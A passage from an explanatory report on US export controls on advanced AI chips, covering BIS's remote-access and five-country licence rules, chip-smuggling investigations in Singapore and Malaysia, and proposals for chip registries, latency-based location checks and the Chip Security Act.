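A new user logging in is much harder to detect than a diverted shipment. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through South Korea to a Chinese company without a licence. Those machines had to cross two borders, but a change of user in a data centre may leave no record outside the operator's own systems.

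### A 50 per cent test for smaller data centres

BIS also announced a broad reading of its October 2023 control, which covers exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS says the phrase includes a restricted company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50 per cent of the total compute.

Unlike the new control, this test appears to have no minimum size. A data centre with 100 H100s that rents 60 to a Chinese company is far below 12 million TPP but fails the 50 per cent test. A data centre with 10,000 that rents 700 to the same company passes both tests. A small operator whose main customer is Chinese can therefore need a licence, while a large operator can rent that customer more than ten times as many chips without one.

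BIS says the older control has always had this meaning and that companies in violation should disclose it voluntarily. The claim about the control's meaning is hard to accept, because BIS said in October 2023 that it was concerned about Chinese use of rented computing and was still evaluating "how it may approach this through a regulatory response" (quoted in Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*). A company reading that statement could reasonably have concluded that BIS had not yet restricted rentals.

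A company that discloses a violation may pay a smaller penalty. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of its illegal shipments. Bosch, a German company that had disclosed its illegal sales to Huawei and cooperated, agreed in June 2026 to pay BIS half the value of the goods, though the cases differed in other ways. An operator that relied on the old guidance would also have to consider whether disclosure would concede a violation it could dispute.

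### Reports on chips and on recommender systems

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. This part of the rule does not require a licence if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and BIS receives monthly reports.

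The exporter has to file the reports. Katten's list of key points assigns this duty to the American recipient, but its detailed account and WilmerHale's assign it to the supplier. Another report covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops.

| | Monthly report | Recommender report |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Chips go to an American-owned recipient in one of the five countries without a licence | A data centre provides restricted companies with compute only for recommender systems |
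| Who files | Exporter | Supplier |
| Main contents | The parties and their ultimate parents, destination, additional end users, product, quantity, TPP and date | The customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks on the customer |
| Timing | By the first business day of the next month | Online, under instructions that BIS may still change |

The monthly deadline is tight. An exporter that ships a server on Friday 29 January 2027 has to report it by Monday 1 February. No minimum quantity appears to apply, so an exporter has to report a shipment whether it is one server for an American company's branch office or 10,000 chips for a cloud provider.

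Together with licence applications for local buyers, these reports should give BIS a fairly good count of new chips entering the five countries legally. They will contain much less information about how the chips are used. If an American cloud company installs 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, the report must identify the company and the destination, but it doesn't have to include a running list of everyone who rents the chips. The company is still subject to the 12 million TPP limit, because the exemption for American-owned recipients applies only to the five-country licence.

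The recommender exclusion depends much more directly on use. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and it cannot generate text, images or software. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend shoes, but it would lose the exclusion if it also used them to train a chatbot at night. The supplier reports the customer's stated use and its own checks. An outsider may struggle to tell the two uses apart, as Epoch AI found when it tried to separate Meta's advertising chips from those for advanced AI.

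The exclusion may also be temporary. The regulation exempts recommender systems once the supplier has reported them, but Katten notes that, according to BIS's introduction to the rule, operators serving these systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### A small local buyer in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian university wants one server with eight H100s. The server has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 per cent of the new rental threshold. The supplier still needs a licence, because the five-country requirement depends on the destination and, unlike the Diffusion Rule, has no exception for small orders. An American bank's branch in the same city can receive an identical server without a licence if the supplier files the monthly report.

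The university has formally lost an annual allowance of about 1,700 H100s, but it never needed the allowance because BIS did not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A local buyer could previously buy without a licence and now needs one even for a single server. Small buyers in countries such as India and Poland are better off under the new rule, since BIS has formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Buyers in about 45 countries now need licences for advanced chips, whoever the user is.

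BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, considering the effect on American national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. A university can show that it keeps its server in a locked room, but it has little influence over its government's export controls.

Buying through a dealer could also be more complicated, because the requirement covers transfers within a country as well as imports. If a dealer in Kuala Lumpur imports ten servers before it has buyers, it may need permission for each later sale unless the original licence covers that sale. A large company that orders directly from the manufacturer avoids that step.

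Small users may find it easier to rent chips than to buy them. The new licence requirement applies to the hardware, so a Malaysian university with no restricted owners or customers can rent chips from an American cloud company's local data centre without a licence. But this gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian competitors, which would need a licence for every server they added.

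The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS applies a presumption of approval, and the UAE government and certain approved companies can receive chips without one. The difference reflects a diplomatic agreement as well as the risk of diversion. BIS linked its July 2026 decision to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure.

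### Can export law control a service?

WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had earlier advised that a company renting out computing capacity did not ship or transmit anything to the user. It had also advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access through cloud services but has not become law. Opponents can cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that it did not already have this power.

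In the rule, according to The Vanguard USA, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal argument depends on the licence covering the export of a chip, or a change in its use abroad, rather than the rental contract. The argument looks strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips and knows who will use them, because export rules already restrict shipments for prohibited uses. It looks weaker when a data centre that bought its chips legally years ago takes a new customer, because BIS then has to argue that a transfer has taken place even though the chips' owner, operator and location are the same.

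BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule, which adds to the doubts about it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be onerous because operators must reliably measure aggregate TPP across all their customers and learn about their customers' business. The government can reply that the threshold leaves small isolated sites outside the new control, and that operators can apply for licences to continue. This answer is better for an operator whose few customers each rent a whole cluster than for a cloud company with thousands of small accounts, which must investigate those accounts before it can know whether it is below the threshold.

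BIS cites the risk of diversion as its reason for treating local companies in the five countries unequally. This distinction has some support, because American officials can investigate and punish American parent companies more easily. But an American-owned data centre can also have a dishonest customer, and a Malaysian hospital is not likely to smuggle chips just because it is in Malaysia. Exempting small local buyers who agreed to the same monthly reports would have tested their conduct more directly, although it would also have encouraged structuring.

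BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or penalties for the foreign companies involved. The rule also allows the Commerce Secretary to add more countries to the list of five.

### Comments in January, licences by February

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or face future export restrictions. Applying by then is not enough, and BIS has not said what happens to an operator that applies in time but has received no answer by the deadline.

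The provision does not define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means more than 12 million TPP. Even if that is right, a data centre renting 100 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies cannot be sure whether it needs a licence, because that depends on whether BIS counts the customers together.

Companies have 60 days from publication to comment. Law firms give the last day as either 18 or 19 January, probably because the sixtieth day, 18 January, is a federal holiday. That leaves BIS about four weeks to consider the comments before existing data centres need their licences, though it could answer some questions sooner through the guidance on its website. As of early December 2026, operators must count their customers and prepare applications even though BIS may still change the rule.

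## Following chips through Singapore and Malaysia

Since early 2025, the governments of Singapore and Malaysia, two of the five countries under the new licence requirement, had been trying to find out where the chips went. Singapore's police could examine what companies declared there, Malaysian officials could visit the data centres, and American investigators could demand sales records from the suppliers. Investigators needed all three kinds of evidence to trace a server to its final user, but the governments did not always share what they had.

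### Billed in Singapore, used elsewhere

Nvidia reports revenue by billing address. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of that revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to 2025 statistics in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The 22 per cent figure seems to cover a single quarter, since HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case* traces it to Nvidia's third-quarter billings. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'* puts Singapore's share at 18 per cent for Nvidia's full 2025 financial year, up from 8.5 per cent a year earlier.

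American lawmakers took the gap as a sign that chips might be passing through to China. But Gao and Hawkins explain in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* that many companies run their purchasing from one office in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. For example, a cloud company could pay in Singapore for servers that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to Japan. The gap therefore cannot be used to estimate smuggling, although it could easily include some smuggled chips.

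Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. His government tracks the 1 per cent that data centres in Singapore use, but it has no control over the rest and cannot see how anyone uses them, according to HeadTopics' *PM Wong Warns Against Singapore-Washing Amid Nvidia Megaspeed Probe*.

### False end users and an anonymous tip

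Singapore's best-documented case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. Police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said he did not know whether the servers had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders", he said, in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

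Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors could not charge anyone with breaking the American ones. They instead charged the men with deceiving the suppliers about who would use the servers. The police had an offence to investigate because the buyers had made statements about end use.

Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026, three of them in a group called Aperia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). They charged a fifth person and two more companies in November. Those two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026).

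That is an average of about 22 servers per transaction. If each server held eight H100s, the usual number, the average deal involved about 180 chips and the total was about 7,300. The average is just below the 200 or so chips at which the Diffusion Rule would have required advance notice to BIS, but the rule did not exist for most of that period, so the size of the deals is not evidence that anyone split orders to avoid giving notice. The deals do show that a large flow can be made up of orders that each look unremarkable. The charges remain unproven, and police have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

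### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, operated on a much larger scale. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025.

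The Financial Times found that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one American server maker between December 2024 and December 2025, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. This matches the earlier figure but covers a shorter period and a single company. Both figures come from trade records, and they should not be added together.

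Nvidia required companies that build servers from its chips to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and were not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. A new business can meet the records requirement by taking over an older company. Megaspeed was the renamed Singapore unit of the gaming business, so it had a corporate history even though it was new to cloud computing.

Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes records of Megaspeed's deals that Reuters obtained. The $13.3 billion total includes loans and customers' deposits as well as equipment orders, so it is not the value of Megaspeed's chips. One entry is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems, or about $3.45 million each, which suggests 72-chip racks. The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba,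 and the agreement was to supply computing power, not hardware.

Such rentals were apparently legal at the time, though BIS now disputes this for some of them. Shipping the chips to China without a licence was illegal. The Reuters records do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China.

### The checks on Megaspeed

American officials had doubts about the company early on. In September 2024, a BIS official visited its data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to a New York Times report summarised in Arabic in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials feared that the company would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no firm proof, and the equipment may have been waiting to be installed.

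The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the American government's own timeline, and The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* gives Singapore's:

| Date | Step | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | No charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026 |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs open their own | Still open for the company and six people |
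| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Unpublished |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS and Singapore officers visit Megaspeed and interview an executive | Findings unpublished |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Some hardware still arrives later |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List | They need licences for American goods, which BIS will probably refuse |

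The June 2025 visit was a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a buyer after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be. If the officers went only to the company's Singapore premises, they could have questioned staff and read documents, but they could not have counted servers in Malaysia.

Nvidia's ban did not immediately end deliveries. A shipment of Nvidia GPU boards arrived for Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it does not approve sales in which the server maker identifies Megaspeed as the customer. This check works only if the server maker knows and names the real buyer. Nvidia could also have shipped the boards before the ban.

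Singapore's police had a similar difficulty when they tried to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. They needed records from Supermicro in the United States. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that Supermicro gave "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little help.

The governments also disagree about when American officials shared their concerns. The New York Times reported that the officials passed them on to Singapore and Malaysia after the 2024 visit. The ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June 2025 check.

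In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over the possible false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role. Investigators still suspect that the company may have made false declarations, but no court has found that it did.

The Entity List decision does not settle the matter either, because BIS cited a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Alibaba, whose subsidiary is also on the list, denies ever diverting chips. The practical effect of the listing is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop purchases of Nvidia processors because most come from a factory in Taiwan and BIS left out a provision that extends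 the list to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, which is convincing for the chips at issue.

Megaspeed says it complies with American export law and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. An honest count, checked by serial number against import records, could answer the main question. Because Megaspeed is paying for the count, it would matter who checked it. Indonesian police who raided a local subsidiary in 2026 reportedly found rows of server racks with the GPUs missing. Someone had evidently moved the chips, but the empty racks are not evidence of where they went.

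### A rack in Shanghai

The clearest proof that chips left Malaysia for China came from a lender's filing. A Chinese company had offered a server rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. The model matched a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

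Gigabyte at first declined to name the original buyer. On 30 November 2026 it said it had delivered the rack as a sample to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, followed by smaller deliveries. The customer, which Gigabyte did not name, had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte has asked the customer to explain.

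The serial number ties one rack to a sale in Malaysia and a building in Shanghai, but it does not show who moved the rack or whether Megaspeed took part. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) also reports that a Bloomberg source said Aperia was the first buyer of some servers at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. That claim rests on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether those servers are among those in Singapore's criminal case.

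A serial number made it possible to trace the rack in a few days, but only because a bank wanted to identify its collateral. No customs officer or inspector found the rack.

### Malaysia controlled exports but not imports

In March 2025 Malaysia formed a task force on its data centres at Washington's request. Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said the Americans wanted to be sure servers reached the right data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Police opened an investigation the following month, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). The trade ministry leads the investigation, and the central bank, tax authority and customs also take part.

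Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must also give at least 30 days' notice for items that are not on the country's list of strategic goods, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025).

Importing the chips still required no permit, so officials lacked the figure they most needed, which was how many chips each company had brought in. If they had known that a company had imported 10,000 chips and had permits to export 500, they could have gone to its data centre and looked for the other 9,500. From export permits alone, they learned only about the companies that applied. A smuggler would not apply, or would describe the servers as something else.

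The trade ministry visited data centres where Speedmatrix rented space, but said the visits were routine and did not clear the company. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, by then trade minister, said he could not see which law to investigate the company under if it had bought GPUs for its own use. Two days later the home minister revealed the police investigation. On 18 November Johari said he had seen no documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Customs was still going through shipping manifests.

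On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies involved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He also wanted Nvidia to share the results of its know-your-customer checks.

His statement is a little surprising, since journalists had found at least one very large importer, Speedmatrix, in commercial databases of trade records. But Malaysia probably lacked an official register that distinguished AI chips from other computer equipment and linked each delivery to a building.

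The government plans to require data centres to disclose how many controlled GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where they are, and who their operators and largest customers are. Chips outside the American controls would be exempt. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, so companies may not have to comply for some time.

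Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says some operators may not know who finally uses the computing power, because they provide only space, power and cooling and their tenants bring their own servers, as Speedmatrix did. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A duty that fell only on operators would therefore miss much of what the government wants to know.

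### What an electricity meter can show

Power use is attractive evidence because a meter records it continuously, without relying on the chips' owner to report it. The type of H100 used in large servers is rated at 700 watts, so a site that has declared 10,000 of them would need 7 megawatts to run the chips at full power. Processors, memory, networking and cooling might bring the total to 12 megawatts.

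If the site uses only 2 megawatts month after month, most of the declared chips are not in heavy use. They may have gone to China, but they may also be idle or still in boxes, so officials would have a good reason to visit. If the site uses 11 megawatts, it is much less likely that most of the chips have gone. But the owner could have removed 1,000 of them, and the drop of about a tenth in power use would look like an ordinary change in workload.

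The meter also cannot identify which equipment is using the power. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so 7,000 of them need about as much power as 10,000 H100s. In a shared building, one tenant's new servers can hide the disappearance of another's. The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or a way to track individual processors.

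Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. This would make it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover for smuggling, but probably not by enough to deter it. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 megawatts would cost about $10.5 million a year. Ten thousand H100s at $30,000 each cost $300 million. Sellers in China were charging about 50 per cent above American prices in 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. A similar premium on these chips would bring in $150 million.

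### Prosecutions and estimates of the total

The American government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Its joint statement on Megaspeed did not give the number of chips in each case. The Commerce Department also said that its penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but that increase covers all export cases, including the Applied Materials penalty, so it is a poor measure of chip smuggling.

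The cases in Singapore and Malaysia give some idea of how investigators find false end users. An informant reports a shipment, or investigators ask a manufacturer about its indirect sales and find a customer whose purchases look too large. Investigators then compare the statement the buyer gave its supplier with shipping records and the equipment on site. In Shanghai, the search instead started with a chip in the wrong place and worked back to its first buyer.

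Estimates of the total vary widely. The Financial Times concluded from dozens of sales contracts and company filings that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Sellers were asking about $489,000 for a rack roughly the size of a large suitcase. If that price was typical and each rack held eight chips, $1 billion would have bought about 2,000 racks, or 16,000 chips.

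The experts in the New York Times report estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in total. At 16,000 a quarter, smugglers would have needed about three years to move 200,000, which is roughly the time between the first controls in October 2022 and late 2025. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but they only weakly confirm each other, because the Financial Times figure is a minimum for one unusual period and nobody knows whether the trade was as large in other years.

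Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of any diversion. The serial number from Shanghai makes it hard to maintain that none took place. The number of chips diverted remains very uncertain, because the people who know it have strong reasons to hide it.

### Two visits and $4.6 billion of hardware

Megaspeed's record illustrates how little a visit can cover. The two known BIS checks were nine months apart, in September and June. If Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of hardware at a steady pace over about a year, more than $3 billion of it could have arrived between the checks. An inspector who confirmed every item in September would not have seen most of the equipment that was there in June.

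Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are operating. One inspector visiting a different site each week would need more than a year to see all 55. A site with 10,000 chips in eight-chip servers would have 1,250 servers to check. At two minutes per serial number, that would take about 42 hours, and the check would be useful only if the inspector brought a list of the serial numbers that should be there.

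American officers also need the host country's agreement to work there. Singapore has offered to facilitate their visits, and Wong said on 24 November that the two governments were working out a way for the United States to do its own enforcement, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Exchanging sales records with serial numbers would probably achieve more than extra visits alone, because officers could then visit the sites where the records did not match. If chips could confirm their own location, as has been proposed, even fewer visits would be needed.

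### Large buyers, small orders and resellers

Megaspeed was too large for the small-buyer problem to explain its case. At about $48,000 a chip, the price its rack orders imply, $4.6 billion would buy around 96,000 chips, more than 50 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer obtain in a year. Officials knew the company's name, and no size threshold would have exempted it. They still needed to find out whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed put them and who was paying for their use.

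In remarks quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and referred to "obviously pass-through shell companies". If the shell companies were obvious, the Commerce Department had the same opportunity as Nvidia to notice them. The department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and did not blacklist it until November 2026.

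Aperia is a better example of an intermediary. Bloomberg described one of its companies as an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, so a supplier had some reason to believe that it would use the servers itself. It allegedly hid that it was buying them for others. Each resale was fairly small, but a check on Aperia's own data centres could have exposed the problem without reports from its buyers.

The Shanghai rack is harder to classify. A buyer with 72 chips would fall below a 100-chip exemption like the one in the earlier invented example. But if those chips match Nvidia's B300, the rack has a TPP of about 3.9 million, the same as about 245 H100s, so an exemption based on TPP might not cover it. Gigabyte's unnamed customer could also be a large company that took one sample, or a front for someone else.

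These cases mainly involve resellers and companies that rented out chips, but investigators are more likely to notice a company that buys billions of dollars of hardware than one that buys a single server. The Financial Times found Chinese distributors openly advertising individual racks. Some of that stock may have come from small buyers whom nobody has investigated.

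## Proposals for chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would give an authority each rack's serial number from the day it left the factory, along with the name of whoever was supposed to hold it. Bloomberg could trace the rack in Shanghai because a lender had recorded its serial number. Malaysia's planned disclosures would be a partial registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, seven of which include a full registry.

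### From the factory to the inspector's list

A registry would work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and first buyer.
2. The buyer confirms delivery and declares the building where it will install the chip.
3. Anyone who sells or moves the chip reports the transfer, and the new holder confirms it.
4. Inspectors pick serial numbers from the register at random and ask the holders to produce those chips.

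In the last step, inspectors must choose which chips to check from the register, not from the racks. Any chip they pick from a rack is obviously present, so checking it wouldn't show whether others are missing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed rules for a chip registry. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. Each country would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and an international technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay on the registry until officials certified their destruction. Without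 that rule, an owner could report working chips as scrap and sell them.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a registry lists one million chips and 2 per cent of them are missing. A randomly chosen chip has a 98 per cent chance of being in its place, so the chance that *n* checks all succeed is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need that figure to be 5 per cent or less:

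n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

They therefore have to check 149 chips. The answer would be the same for a registry of ten million, but it rises quickly when fewer chips are missing:

| Share missing | Missing chips out of one million | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |

A 2 per cent loss is a lot to tolerate, because 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months at the speed Heim and Egan assume.

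The number of checks is small, but their cost depends on where the chips are. Suppose a visit costs $2,000 in travel and staff time, and reading each serial number costs another $2. If all the chips are in one data centre, checking 149 costs about $2,300, or $15 each. If they are instead spread across the 5,000 small buyers in the first section's example, with 40 chips each, a random sample of 149 would require visits to about 147 buyers and cost about $294,000, or nearly $2,000 per chip.

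Checking all 40 chips at each stop could save inspectors money, but only if the missing chips are spread thinly across many buyers. If 100 of the 5,000 buyers have sold all their chips, 2 per cent of the chips are again missing. Inspectors would still need about 147 visits to be 95 per cent sure of reaching one of those buyers, because the first chip they looked for at each site would show whether the buyer had sold its chips.

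### Timing a reply

Checking locations remotely would avoid most of that travel, and it costs about the same for a scattered chip as for one in a large data centre. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

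maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply over fibre 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 400 kilometres. Signals travel faster by radio than through fibre, so a cautious authority would allow 600 kilometres. Either way, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

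Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so the method is suited to identifying a country or region, not a building. It is less reliable near borders. For example, a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out a site in southern China.

The chip's key is the main security weakness. If smugglers extracted it, a cheap computer in Malaysia could reply to location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. A chip that is offline can't reply, and some honest owners keep their systems offline for security.

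Location checks could help enforce limits on shipments, but they would do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, because an H100 in Johor has the same response time whether a Chinese developer or a Malaysian hospital is renting it.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips. It can reportedly estimate which country the chips are in, but smugglers would not install it.

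### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

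The March text of the bill requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would decide which kinds qualify. That is looser than the tracking law its supporters often describe. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged". Besides a timed signal, the options include site inspections and company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). ZDNet Korea adds that existing security practices could count and that the department could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. If the department accepted company statements alone, officials would know little more than they would have from the Diffusion Rule's certificates.

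Inspections under the bill might also be easy to prepare for. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is about inspection, not law. The sampling arithmetic also supports it, since the figure of 149 assumes that holders cannot predict which chips inspectors will check.

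The duty covers any advanced chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so the passage Rehman quotes has no exemption for small orders. The passage also gives the department up to a year to impose the duty. Chips already abroad would apparently be exempt unless someone transferred them.

The industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to MIT Technology Review, which first reported the conversations. Foster's account is plausible because timing a signal is simple, but protecting the keys on millions of chips against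 well-funded smugglers is much harder, and nobody has tested that at scale.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has not yet passed this year's defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

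### Finding out what a chip computed

In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using chip records to check training runs as well as locations. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick registered chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer which run had produced them. They could then repeat a small part of that run to see whether it gave the same weights.

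Inspectors need to check only a few chips because a large training run leaves evidence on many of them. If a run uses 50,000 of one million registered chips, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those used. But sampling works only if every chip is on the register, so Shavit also wanted authorities to track chips from the factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten still rely on both the tracking and the repeated calculations. Later plans add much more physical supervision, because chips on the market don't keep secure records of this kind. In the control regime Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors have continuous access to the chips, cameras monitor the machines, and separate instruments measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remain, the operator switches the chips off.

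More automatic methods may come later. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes hardware that would report its computation to the chips' custodian and directly to an international agency. The custodian would also have to report the figures to an agency in its own country. Scher and colleagues expected secure on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress.

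Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A scheme that checks only training would miss this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

### Where to set the threshold

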